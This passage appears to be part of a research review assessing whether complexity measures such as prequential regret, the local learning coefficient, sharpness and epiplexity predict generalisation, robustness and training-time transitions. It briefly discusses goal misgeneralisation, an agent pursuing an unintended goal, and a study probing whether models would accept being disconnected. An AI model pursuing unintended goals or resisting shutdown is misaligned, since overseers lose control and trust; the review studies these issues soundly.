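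Wilson presents the double-descent result again in 2025, for a ResNet and for a linear model with random features, and argues that double descent is not unique to neural networks. He also co-wrote the 2020 study, so this is not an independent replication.

### Prequential regret

Yang and colleagues tested whether prequential regret predicts the generalisation gap. They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, using three depths, three strengths of weight decay, three batch sizes, four random seeds and five samples of 15,000 images. They encoded each sample in up to 40 blocks of growing size, continuing to train the same network after each block, and divided the final regret by the number of images. They calculated correlations only for networks with training accuracy above 85%.

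| Type of correlation | With the gap in loss | With the gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson (closeness to a straight line) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Spearman (agreement between rankings) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Kendall (pairs ranked correctly minus pairs ranked wrongly) | 0.68 | 0.69 |

A Kendall coefficient of 0.68 means that regret ranked about 84% of pairs correctly and roughly one pair in six incorrectly, an error rate that is not obvious from the figure of 0.92.

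Regret did better than all six rival measures, which estimate how much information a network's weights or internal activations hold about its training data. The margin was sometimes small. The best rival had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the gap in loss, compared with 0.88 for regret. The team took the rivals' scores from an earlier paper that used the same grid of settings. Parameter count was not one of the rivals.

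On CIFAR-100, the team trained 99 networks and again found Pearson correlations of 0.9 or higher. Eighty-seven were versions of ResNet-34 that differed only in weight decay, dropout or random seed, so size can't explain most of the variation. The other 12 used four different sizes. The team reports only the combined correlation, though one for the 87 alone would have settled whether size explains the result. Three networks had negative regret, which can't represent a description length. They classified fewer than a quarter of their training images correctly, and Yang and colleagues say their theory does not apply to networks trained this poorly.

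A more basic problem is that regret is partly a measurement of performance on fresh data. The two quantities in the correlation are

regret per image = average loss on each block before training on it − final training loss

gap in loss = average loss on test images − final training loss

Both expressions start from a loss on images that the network has not yet trained on, and both subtract the same final training loss. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the last block holds about 12% of the images, or roughly 1,800. To encode it, the sender measures the loss on new images of a network that has almost finished training, much as engineers do when they validate a model on held-out data. A high correlation between the two expressions is therefore unsurprising and may have little to do with complexity.

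One check would be whether the loss on the last block alone predicts the gap as well as regret does. If so, the earlier blocks add nothing to the prediction, and they account for most of what makes regret a description length. Dziugaite and colleagues similarly argue that held-out tests in general estimate the error accurately but don't explain why it is low.

The theorem that links regret to the gap gives little practical support either, so the evidence for regret as a predictor comes from the correlations. For networks trained without randomness, the theorem multiplies the expected regret by 2/δ, where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. At 95% confidence, the factor is 40. If the expected regret were half a bit per image, or 7,500 bits in total, the multiplied value would be 300,000 bits. Sending all 15,000 labels without a model takes only about 50,000 bits, so such a bound would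 guarantee nothing.

### The LLC at a fixed size

Lau and colleagues' experiments control for size most cleanly, because every network is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The team varied one training choice at a time and repeated each setting with five random seeds:

| Choice varied | Values | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5 values from 0.005 to 0.2 | 30,000 |
| Batch size | 7 values from 16 to 1,024 | 100,000 |
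| Momentum | 10 values from 0 to 0.9 | 20,000 |

Momentum carries part of each training step over into the next. The 22 settings gave 110 networks, but the team dropped a few because the sampler had failed. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all gave lower LLC estimates and higher accuracy on fresh images. The pattern was similar when the team repeated the first two experiments with a momentum of 0.9. The LLC could distinguish networks that the training loss could not, because the training loss fell to zero in most runs.

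This is an advantage over parameter count, which is identical for all 110 networks. But the team shows the results as curves and gives no correlation coefficient, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation in accuracy the LLC explains.

The learning rate could also affect both the LLC and the accuracy without any link between the two. Jiang and colleagues warn about this problem when an experiment changes only one or two training choices. In the learning-rate experiment, five values and five seeds give 25 networks and 300 pairs. If accuracy always rose with the learning rate, a measure that recorded only the learning rate would rank all 250 pairs with different learning rates correctly and order the other 50 at random, for a Kendall coefficient of 0.83. To show that the LLC adds information, the team would need to compare networks with the same learning rate and different seeds, but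 it doesn't report that comparison.

The networks in the batch-size experiment also received different amounts of training. All of them trained for 100,000 steps, which is 32 passes through the training images at a batch size of 16 and 2,048 passes at 1,024. The networks with large batches therefore had far more opportunity to fit small details of the training set, which might raise both the LLC and the gap. Jiang and colleagues' rule of stopping at a fixed training loss would have reduced this difference in training.

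The team also did not compare the LLC with other measures that can vary at a fixed network size. In the 2020 study, measures based on the magnitude of the weights did well on changes in learning rate, and a curvature measure ranked the components of Pythia-1B almost exactly as the LLC did. Either might have followed the same pattern as the LLC in ResNet-18. The experiments also did not vary width or depth, which caused the most trouble for earlier measures.

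In further runs, Lau and colleagues penalised large weights and found that a stronger penalty gave a lower LLC. They also compared ordinary training on MNIST with entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find broad regions of low loss, and the entropy-SGD solutions had lower LLC estimates. Both results suggest that the estimate responds to training methods meant to favour simpler solutions. For the MNIST comparison, Lau and colleagues don't report whether the entropy-SGD solutions did better on fresh data.

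### Language models

None of the three studies covers large language models. Lau and colleagues used their small transformer only to check that LLC estimates were stable, and Yang and colleagues left transformers and language data to future work.

Wilson cites the compression bounds of Lotfi, Finzi and their colleagues as evidence that complexity also explains generalisation in models with billions of parameters. But an upper bound on average loss can be correct and still rank models in the wrong order, as these bounds did with the LLaMA 2 models.

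The image experiments may not transfer easily to language models. If a language model is trained on each piece of text only once, every example is new to it at that point, so its loss on training text and on similar new text should be almost the same. That leaves hardly any gap for a complexity measure to predict.

Fine-tuning would make a better test, because developers often train on a small dataset several times over and the model can memorise it. A team could train a hundred or more LoRA adapters of the same rank on the same data, vary the learning rate, batch size and weight decay one at a time, and stop each at the same training loss. The adapters would have equal parameter counts, so size could not explain any correlation between complexity and the gap. Comparing adapters that differ only in their random seed would rule out the training choices as an explanation too. Adapters are small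 enough for a university laboratory to run this test.

Even a successful test of this kind would have limited practical value for data like the training data, because a developer can measure the generalization gap directly. With 10,000 held-out images, the standard error of an accuracy near 86% is about a third of a percentage point, and measuring accuracy requires no Hessian, sampler or retraining. A complexity measure is more useful when nobody can collect representative test data in advance, such as when the network will receive inputs unlike any it has seen.

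## Testing complexity against unfamiliar inputs

Deployed models receive inputs that their developers never tested, and good scores on new data similar to the training data are a weak guide to how the models will handle those inputs. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, changing only the random seed between runs. For each pair, the model has to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) reports that all 100 networks scored almost equally on new MNLI pairs. Their accuracy on one part of HANS, a second dataset, ranged from 5% to 55%.

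HANS contains sentence pairs for which common shortcuts give the wrong answer. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. This often works, but "the judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer thanked the judge". The 100 networks have the same number of parameters, the same training data and nearly the same test score, so none of these measures distinguishes a network that relies on the shortcut from one that doesn't.

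### Accuracy and predictability

Generalisation is accuracy on new inputs. Predictability, which matters more for safety, is how well people can foresee what a network will do. A network that gets every HANS pair wrong generalises badly to HANS, but people can easily predict its behaviour on HANS after trying a few pairs.

Held-out tests make a network's failure rate predictable only for inputs like those in the test. A developer who sees no failures in 10,000 held-out cases can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such inputs is below about 0.03%. But if 1 in 100 inputs in deployment is of a kind that the test omitted, and the network fails on all of those, the overall rate could be just over 1%, more than 30 times that limit.

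A system may also keep its abilities on unfamiliar inputs but use them for a goal that nobody intended, as the agent that ignored the coin did. Levine describes this failure as goal misgeneralisation. Existing theory mostly covers test data drawn from the same source as the training data, and Levine lists a predictive theory for other data as an open problem.

Since nobody can try every unfamiliar input, researchers use narrower tests. Some ask a model the same question many times and check whether its answers agree. Others use a test set, such as HANS, that differs in kind from the training data. Most evidence on raw size comes from repeated questions, while most evidence on curvature comes from unusual test sets.

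### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, collected at least 30 answers from each model to each question and split the model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its individual answers around that average. The team defines error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake.

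The table shows this calculation for a four-option question, using the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the model's answer and the correct one. The Brier score is one of three scoring rules in the study.

| Model's behaviour | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same wrong answer | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks among the four options at random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
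| Right nine times in ten, otherwise always the same wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The most accurate model in the table has the highest incoherence. If a model's wrong answers to a question are all the same, its incoherence on that question equals the share of its answers that are right. Such a model therefore becomes more incoherent when it improves from 10% to 50% correct on a hard question, though most people would call it more reliable.

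In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and open Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, all of which are now several generations old. The tasks were multiple-choice questions from GPQA and MMLU (a general-knowledge benchmark), software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being disconnected.

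The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. The team grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As the models grew, incoherence fell on the easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 models did not. In a separate experiment, the team trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an optimiser step by step. Bias and variance both fell with size, but bias fell much faster, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

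Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did. On questions where models reasoned for longer, more of their error came from variance, and Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same incoherence at a given reasoning length. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the team also compared answers to the same question. Answers with more reasoning than the median for that question were considerably more incoherent than those with less, at similar accuracy. But giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

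*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* explains the comparison within questions differently. A long chain of reasoning can plausibly end at more of the answer options than a short one, whichever model produces it. If so, the result reflects the questions rather than the models. The correlation would remain, so a monitoring team could still treat unusually long reasoning as a sign that the model might answer differently next time, but could not conclude that longer reasoning makes a model less coherent.

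Other critics object to the measure itself. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the technical definition of incoherence differs from the everyday meaning, and the table above supports this. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines several kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI will fail more often through something like an industrial accident than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tasks are a poor test of this prediction, because nearly all had a clear correct answer. They themselves worry that consistent errors would dominate if developers trained a capable model towards a badly specified goal.

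The result is still useful for judging raw size as a measure. A larger model is usually more accurate, but an evaluator can't tell from its size whether its remaining errors will be repeatable. Another measure might predict this better, although the study did not test any of the other three.

### Size and reliability in earlier models

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) examined whether people could tell in advance when a model would fail. The team tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information, with 15 phrasings for each task. They rated every question by how hard people expected it to be, and sorted the answers into correct, wrong and avoidant. Avoidant answers were refusals, evasions or text that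 didn't answer the question.

People's expectations of difficulty predicted errors, but there was almost no level of difficulty at which a model could be trusted completely. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on the easy ones.

Larger models gave more correct answers, but not fewer wrong ones, because they avoided fewer questions. Suppose a small model answers 20 questions in 100 correctly, avoids 50 and gets 30 wrong, while a larger one answers 60 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The larger model is three times as accurate, but when it does not answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer 88% of the time, compared with 38% for the small model. People checking the answers often accepted wrong ones as correct, so human supervision did not make up for the drop in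 avoidance.

The study also separated the effect of size from that of later training to follow instructions by comparing nine pairs of models that differed only in that training. Instruction training greatly reduced avoidance, increased wrong answers, and made models more consistent across phrasings of the same question. A model could therefore become more consistent while it stayed just as hard to tell what it could and could not do.

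These results are now mainly of historical interest because the study left out models that reason at length or use tools. In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same faults in o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The examples show that the faults persisted, but not how common they were.

Later studies on narrower tasks also found that size and accuracy are incomplete guides. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* asked three chatbots to judge whether sentences were grammatical. GPT-4, the largest, did best, but GPT-3.5 did not outperform the smaller Bard. *Beyond accuracy*, which did not examine size, ran twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task. Several made no errors in the runs they completed but failed entirely in others, so a single completed run would have ranked them among the best.

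### Sharpness on unfamiliar inputs

Sharpness has been tested more broadly on unfamiliar inputs than any other measure related to effective dimension or the local learning coefficient (LLC). Researchers had expected flat solutions to be more robust, reasoning that a change in the inputs shifts the loss landscape slightly and that a flat solution still has a low loss after a small shift.

Andriushchenko and colleagues measured how far the training loss rises under the worst small change to the weights. They limited the change to each weight in proportion to its size, so rescaling a network's layers doesn't affect the result. This answers Dinh and colleagues' objection to ordinary sharpness. The networks within each group had the same architecture and training data.

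| Networks | Unfamiliar inputs | Correlation of sharpness with error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Artworks, sketches and unusually hard photographs | Near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | The same | Negative |
| 50 of the BERT networks | Three parts of HANS | At most 0.04, sometimes slightly negative |
| ResNet-18s and vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 (200 of each) | Corrupted images | No clear trend |

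A negative correlation means that sharper networks made fewer errors, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The learning rate probably explains the result for CLIP. High learning rates tend to produce flat solutions, but they also move a fine-tuned model further from its original weights. CLIP's original training data were far more varied than ImageNet, so moving away from its original weights makes it worse at recognising sketches and artworks. Sharpness mostly reflected the learning rate, which can help or harm performance depending on the set-up.

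The BERT networks differ only in their random seed, so the learning rate cannot explain their result. Their error rates on one part of HANS ranged from 45% to 95%, and sharpness was almost useless for ranking them. With 50 networks, chance alone produces rank correlations of up to about 0.19 in either direction, so the experiment could have missed a weak relation but probably not a strong one.

There may be no single definition of sharpness that works for every dataset. Andriushchenko and colleagues illustrate this with a small linear network whose effective weights can be compared directly. With suitable scaling, its average sharpness under random changes equals the sum of the absolute values of those weights, and its worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. Of two solutions with effective weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the first has lower average sharpness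 (1 against 2), but the second has lower worst-case sharpness (0.5 against 1). Average sharpness is the better guide when only a few inputs matter for the task, and worst-case sharpness is better when they all matter. An evaluator would therefore need to know how many inputs matter before choosing a measure.

*Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* (2024) derives a theoretical bound on error under changing data and reaches the opposite conclusion, that sharpness harms generalisation. But a valid bound can misrank real networks, as the LLaMA 2 bounds did, so an evaluator choosing between networks should give more weight to the measured rankings.

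Those rankings are also a reason to expect less of the LLC, because its estimator resembles average sharpness, which did no better than worst-case sharpness on the ImageNet and CLIP models. Sharpness is less closely related to effective dimension, because a network can have one very steep direction and few other steep ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues did not test the LLC or effective dimension directly.

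### Description length and transfer

Research on description length has produced a more encouraging result. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines epiplexity as the size of the model in the two-part code that gives the shortest total message within a fixed computing budget. It measures how much structure a learner with that budget can extract from a dataset. A simple estimate is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss, which is the prequential regret described earlier. Repetitive text and random noise both score low, because the first has little structure to learn and the second has none that a learner can extract.

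Finzi and colleagues expect data with higher epiplexity to produce models that do better on unfamiliar tasks, because a model can reuse parts of what it learns for one task in another. They found that some ways of ordering the same data gave a worse training loss but better performance on unfamiliar inputs. They caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on a particular task, since the structure a model has learned may be irrelevant to that task.

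Su, Potapczynski and colleagues tested this prediction, which they describe as "largely untested", in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026). They trained five language models of 124 million parameters, each on 15 billion tokens of scientific preprints, computer code, web pages, medical papers or Wikipedia. They then gave all five models the same seven benchmarks without further training. Average accuracy had a correlation of 0.88 with epiplexity and 0.01 with the overall size of the weights.

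Parameter count cannot explain the result, because it was the same for all five models. But with only five models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about zero to 0.99. Some training sources may also have resembled the benchmarks more than others did.

The team then built a method that chooses training data to increase epiplexity. At 1.3 billion parameters, it raised average accuracy on ten benchmarks to 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best rival method and 42.2% with no selection. At 124 million parameters, it was only 0.1 points ahead of the rival. These data-selection experiments don't show whether description length can distinguish two finished models trained on the same data, which a safety team would usually need to know.

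### Reasons for hope and doubt

Little published work relates the LLC to behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, so the case for using it to predict that behaviour is still mostly theoretical. In modular addition, LLC estimates were higher for memorising solutions than for general ones that fitted the training sums equally well. If the same holds for other tasks, a low LLC would suggest that a network has learned a rule that extends beyond its training data.

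*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves a result of this kind for rules that use only k of the n available input features. If the true rule is one of these, then with probability at least 1 − δ, any such rule that fits m training examples perfectly is right on at least a share 1 − ε of new inputs, provided that

m ≥ C × (V + k log n)/(rε) × log(1/(δrε))

C is a constant, V measures how varied the allowed rules are, and r, between 0 and 1, describes how much the new inputs overlap with the training inputs. The overlap has to hold only for features that the learned rule or the true rule uses, so everything else about the inputs can change. Irrelevant features add little to the number of examples needed, since going from a thousand features to a million only doubles the term k log n.

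This guarantee doesn't cover the coin game. The true rule depends on the coin's position and the learned rule on the right-hand end of the level, and the two always coincided in training. Levels with the coin elsewhere don't overlap with the training levels on those two features, so the theorem doesn't apply. It protects against changes in irrelevant features, but not against a shortcut that worked throughout training. Nobody has shown, moreover, that a low LLC or a short description means that a network uses few features.

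These measures depend on the data used to calculate them, which is a more basic reason for doubt. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) and Cullen and colleagues both define the LLC at a minimum of the average loss over the distribution that generates the data, so inputs that this distribution never produces cannot affect the result.

The model behind toy loss A, whose output w1x1 + w2x2 should always be zero, makes the problem concrete. If x2 is zero in every training example, the loss is just w1². Compare a network with both weights at 0 and a network with w1 at 0 and w2 at 100:

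| | w2 = 0 | w2 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 2 | 2 |
| Training loss | 0 | 0 |
| Effective dimension at α = 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| LLC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output when x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 | 0 | 100 |

An ideal code that depends only on the size of the good region would also give both networks the same description length. Weight decay would normally pull w2 towards zero, so ordinary training makes this extreme case unlikely. But any protection comes from the training method, and a researcher cannot use the measures to confirm that it worked. The researcher could add unusual inputs to the sample and measure again, but could also run the network on those inputs and look at the output.

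It is also unclear whether low complexity should count for or against a network. Memorising networks are complex and fail on new inputs, but the shortcuts that HANS exposes are simple and also fail, as does "move right" in the coin game. An evaluator who finds that one network has a lower LLC than another would have to know which kind of failure to expect before treating the difference as a good or bad sign.

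McCoy's 100 BERT networks would be a good test of whether complexity measures predict accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. A team could estimate each network's LLC, effective dimension and compressed length from the MNLI training data alone, then compare the rankings with accuracy on HANS. The networks are already matched on size, training data, training recipe and ordinary test score, so a strong correlation in either direction would add information beyond those factors.

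## Testing whether complexity warns of changes during training

The tests so far used networks that had finished training. A developer can also measure a network's complexity repeatedly during training and watch for sudden changes. If these reliably came before changes in behaviour, the developer could pause the run, test the network more closely, or return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights).

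Ordinary tests give little warning of changes during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that an ability can appear after a little extra training, so good test results at one checkpoint offer limited assurance about the final model. A change can also be hard to see in the average loss, which combines the effects of many abilities that a network learns at different times. If one token in 1,000 depends on an ability, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 nats to 1, the average loss falls by only 0.004 nats.

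### Why the theory expects jumps

Singular learning theory predicts sudden changes in the local learning coefficient (LLC). In the theory, a Bayesian learner favours the solution with the lowest free energy, nL + λ ln n, where n is the number of examples, L is the loss and λ is the LLC. As n grows, the loss matters more relative to the LLC. Suppose a network can represent a simple solution with a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 20, and a more accurate solution with a loss of 0.45 and an LLC of 80.

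| Examples, n | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, accurate solution | Learner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 638 | 1,003 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 5,184 | 5,237 | Simple |
| 20,000 | 10,198 | 9,792 | Accurate |
| 100,000 | 50,230 | 45,921 | Accurate |

The preference switches when n/ln n equals the difference in LLC divided by the difference in loss. Here that ratio is 60/0.05, or 1,200, so the switch happens at about 11,200 examples. It is abrupt because a region's weight depends exponentially on its free energy. At 11,000 examples the learner favours the simple solution by about 4,000 to 1, and at 11,400 it favours the accurate one by about 14,000 to 1.

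Parameter count can't explain this switch. In the classical formula, which Levine presents alongside the singular one, the complexity penalty is (d/2) ln n. Both solutions belong to the same network, so d and the penalty are the same for both, and the learner should settle on the more accurate solution from the start. The LLC gives a reason why a network might settle on a less accurate solution first.

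However, the formula does not imply that the LLC will warn of the switch in advance. The loss falls from 0.50 to 0.45 at the same moment as the LLC rises from 20 to 80, because both describe the learner's current solution. To forecast the switch, a developer would need the loss and LLC of the accurate solution before the network had reached it. The LLC could still be useful if it changed when the average loss barely did, or if a network reorganised its weights before its outputs changed, but establishing either possibility requires evidence from real training runs.

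The theory also concerns Bayesian learning, and Levine lists its connection to gradient descent as an open problem even for deep linear networks. The training loss of these networks can fall in steps, with long plateaus near saddle points, where the loss still decreases in some directions. The LLC is undefined at saddle points because its definition requires a minimum.

### Stages in two small transformers

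Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two attention layers, trained on ordinary text. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned in-context linear regression. Each sequence in this task lists input-output pairs that follow a hidden linear rule, and the model must infer the rule from the earlier pairs to predict the next output.

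The team smoothed each LLC curve and marked a boundary wherever it levelled off, which divided each training run into five stages. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure during each stage.

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | Learned which token tends to follow each token |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | Began to use word position and learned common short phrases |
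| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Began to form attention heads that look at the previous token |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Formed induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict what followed it |
| Language 5 | From 17,000 | No significant change found |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | Learned the best prediction that ignores the earlier pairs |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learned to infer the rule from the earlier pairs |
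| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | Became worse at inferring the rule when inputs were unusually large |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | Remained fragile on large inputs, while many weights shrank to zero |
| Regression 5 | From 320,000 | No significant change found |

The LLC estimate rose in some stages, as the free-energy account predicts when the loss falls. But the estimate fell in the third language stage and in the third and fourth regression stages. Hoogland and colleagues say that existing theories of how networks develop do not explain these decreases.

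The regression model gives the clearest example of a change that the loss did not show. During stages 3 and 4, its predictions on typical sequences kept improving, but it got worse at inferring the rule on sequences with unusually large inputs. Over the same period, many weights in its final normalisation layer, which rescales the signals before the output, went to zero, so its predictions came to depend on only a few internal dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the fall in the LLC, since many parameters no longer affected the output.

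A developer who watched only the average loss would have seen steady progress. The LLC estimate fell, but a developer might have welcomed this as a sign that the network had found a simpler solution. Only a direct test on large inputs would have revealed the problem.

The nearest thing to an early warning in these results is the fall in the LLC estimate during the third language stage. It came before the model completed its induction heads in the fourth stage and became much better at using earlier text. In hindsight, the fall looks like up to 2,000 steps of warning. But nobody had predicted that a fall would precede the new ability, and in the regression model a fall accompanied a loss of robustness instead. A measure designed for induction circuits showed an earlier sign in the second stage, when the attention heads that would later form the circuit began to pass information to each other.

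The method for finding stages also depends on hindsight, because a plateau is hard to recognise until it ends and the smoothing uses measurements from both sides of each point. Still, similar stages appeared when the team repeated training with different random seeds, so the boundaries were not specific to one run. For the regression model, statistics calculated from the Hessian did not show the same clear boundaries, so the LLC estimate seems to have detected something that curvature did not. Ji and colleagues did not find this difference in Pythia-1B.

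### When a general solution gives way

A network can also lose a useful general ability while it gets better at its training task. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied such a case, in which they knew both the general solution and the specialized one exactly. They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on in-context linear regression, drawing the hidden rules for each from a fixed list of between one and 32,768 rules. They also trained a version with an unlimited supply of new rules.

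A transformer can solve this task in two ways:

- The general solution estimates the rule from the pairs in the sequence, using a standard method called ridge regression. It works equally well for rules that are not on the list.
- The specialised solution memorises the list and gives more weight to the rules that fit the pairs well. It is more accurate for rules on the list and less accurate for others.

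With lists of 16 to 128 rules, the transformers first approached the general solution and then turned towards the specialised one. Their error on new rules fell and later rose again. With 182 or 256 rules, they ended up between the two solutions. With 362 rules or more, they reached the general solution and stayed there.

The free-energy formula may explain this. As the list grows, the specialised solution has more to memorise, so its LLC should rise, while its advantage in loss shrinks. Both effects delay the switch. In the earlier numerical example, reducing the difference in loss from 0.05 to 0.001 would delay the switch from about 11,200 examples to about 820,000. A network with a long enough list might therefore not switch during a normal training run.

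To check this, Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of fully trained transformers. Among those that had specialised, the estimate rose with the length of the list. It passed the estimate for the general solution at about the list length where transformers began to approach the general solution first. This agrees with the theory, but two other results fit less well. The estimates stopped rising above 32 rules, possibly because the transformers had learned the specialised solution only approximately. The theory also implies that every transformer should eventually specialise, but those with 362 rules or more showed no sign of this. The team suggests that possible reasons include too little training, limited capacity and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning.

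These estimates help explain why the switch happens. But they come from networks that had finished training, so they can't show whether the LLC changes before a network starts to lose its general ability.

### Regret and complexity in a gridworld

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to this setting by replacing the loss with regret. Regret is the difference between the highest average reward any policy could earn and the average reward of the agent's current policy. The paper measures the LLC on the regret landscape, which is the surface that regret forms over all parameter settings.

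They prove that the free energy is approximately nG + λ ln n, where G is the regret and n is the number of episodes (attempts at the task). The result again applies to an idealised Bayesian learner and assumes that no episode can earn more than an optimal policy would from the same starting position. This assumption holds when the environment has no randomness and the network can represent an optimal policy.

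The team tested the theory on a simple game in which a mouse searches for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random position in the rest. Shorter routes earned more reward. The game has only 14,520 possible arrangements, so the team could calculate regret exactly. They estimated the LLC in 25 training runs that differed only in their random seed.

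| Phase | What the mouse does | Average LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

At each switch between phases, the regret dropped sharply and the LLC estimate rose sharply, as the theory predicts. Elliott and colleagues describe the two changes as simultaneous and don't report that the LLC moved first, so tracking the regret would have revealed the switch just as well.

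Late in phase 3, the LLC estimate declined gradually in every run, though neither the policy nor the regret changed much. The researchers think training was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. A safety team that treated every movement of the LLC as an alarm would have investigated an agent whose behaviour had hardly changed.

The training settings predicted the timing of one switch surprisingly well. Elliott and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of training steps that the switch from phase 1 to phase 2 takes:

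steps ≈ −180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

Here α is the share of episodes with the cheese in a random position, and γ is the discount factor, the fraction of the reward that remains after each extra step on the route. With α at 0.6 and γ at 0.98, the formula gives about 990 steps. It had an R² of 0.993 and a maximum error of 9.1%. The team fitted it after the runs, so its accuracy on new settings is unproven. But it uses only numbers that a developer chooses before training, so an LLC alarm would have to provide information that the formula does not.

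### Evidence after the fact

*Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the current evidence on the LLC "largely retrospective", because researchers have found transitions and matched them to known events only after training. According to this 2026 survey, nobody has yet shown that the LLC can predict a transition in advance. The studies of transformers and the gridworld support that judgement. Levine likewise calls the validation of this research preliminary and notes that most of it concerns relatively small networks.

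The survey makes the same criticism of nearly all internal warning signs. Researchers usually study a finished mechanism, design a measure that detects it, and then apply the measure to saved checkpoints. By then they know which ability to look for and roughly when it appeared. They can also choose smoothing and thresholds that make the change easy to see, while a developer must choose them mid-run without that knowledge.

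Some evidence suggests that internal changes can come early enough to be useful. The survey cites work in which attention patterns that follow grammatical structure formed before a language model improved on a grammar test. In another case, circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before performance improved. Researchers found both with measures aimed at a particular mechanism. As Hoogland and colleagues point out, the LLC doesn't require knowing which mechanism to look for. This is its main attraction for a team worried about unanticipated abilities.

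A change in the LLC doesn't show what is changing in the model or whether the change is desirable. The estimate rose as the mouse got better at finding cheese. In theory, it should also rise when Carroll's transformers switch from the general solution to the specialised one, but that rise would accompany worse performance on new rules. In Hoogland's regression model, the estimate fell as the model became less robust. At most, a team could use an alarm based on the LLC to decide when to run more tests.

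Refined versions of the LLC might narrow the search. Researchers can restrict the estimate to the weights of one attention head, or calculate it on one kind of data, such as computer code. The survey describes an experiment in which heads with different roles had different LLC curves during training. But these estimates take a lot of computation, and researchers have so far tried them only on toy models.

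### What a prospective test would need

A convincing test would settle its rules before training starts:

1. Fix the sampler settings, the size of the LLC movement that counts as an alarm, and the number of steps within which a change in behaviour must follow.
2. Choose the behavioural tests and decide how large a change in their results counts as a transition.
3. Estimate the LLC during training from the checkpoints available so far, and record each alarm before looking at the behavioural results.
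4. Include runs in which no transition happens, and count false alarms as well as missed transitions.
5. Compare the alarms with forecasts based on the loss, the number of training steps, the training settings and a curvature measure.

Carroll's transformers would suit such a test. They lose their general solution when trained on 128 rules but keep it when trained on 362, although the architecture and type of task are the same. A team could estimate the LLC throughout both kinds of run and see whether it changes before the error on new rules starts to rise. If it changes just as much in the runs that keep the general solution, it is not a useful warning.

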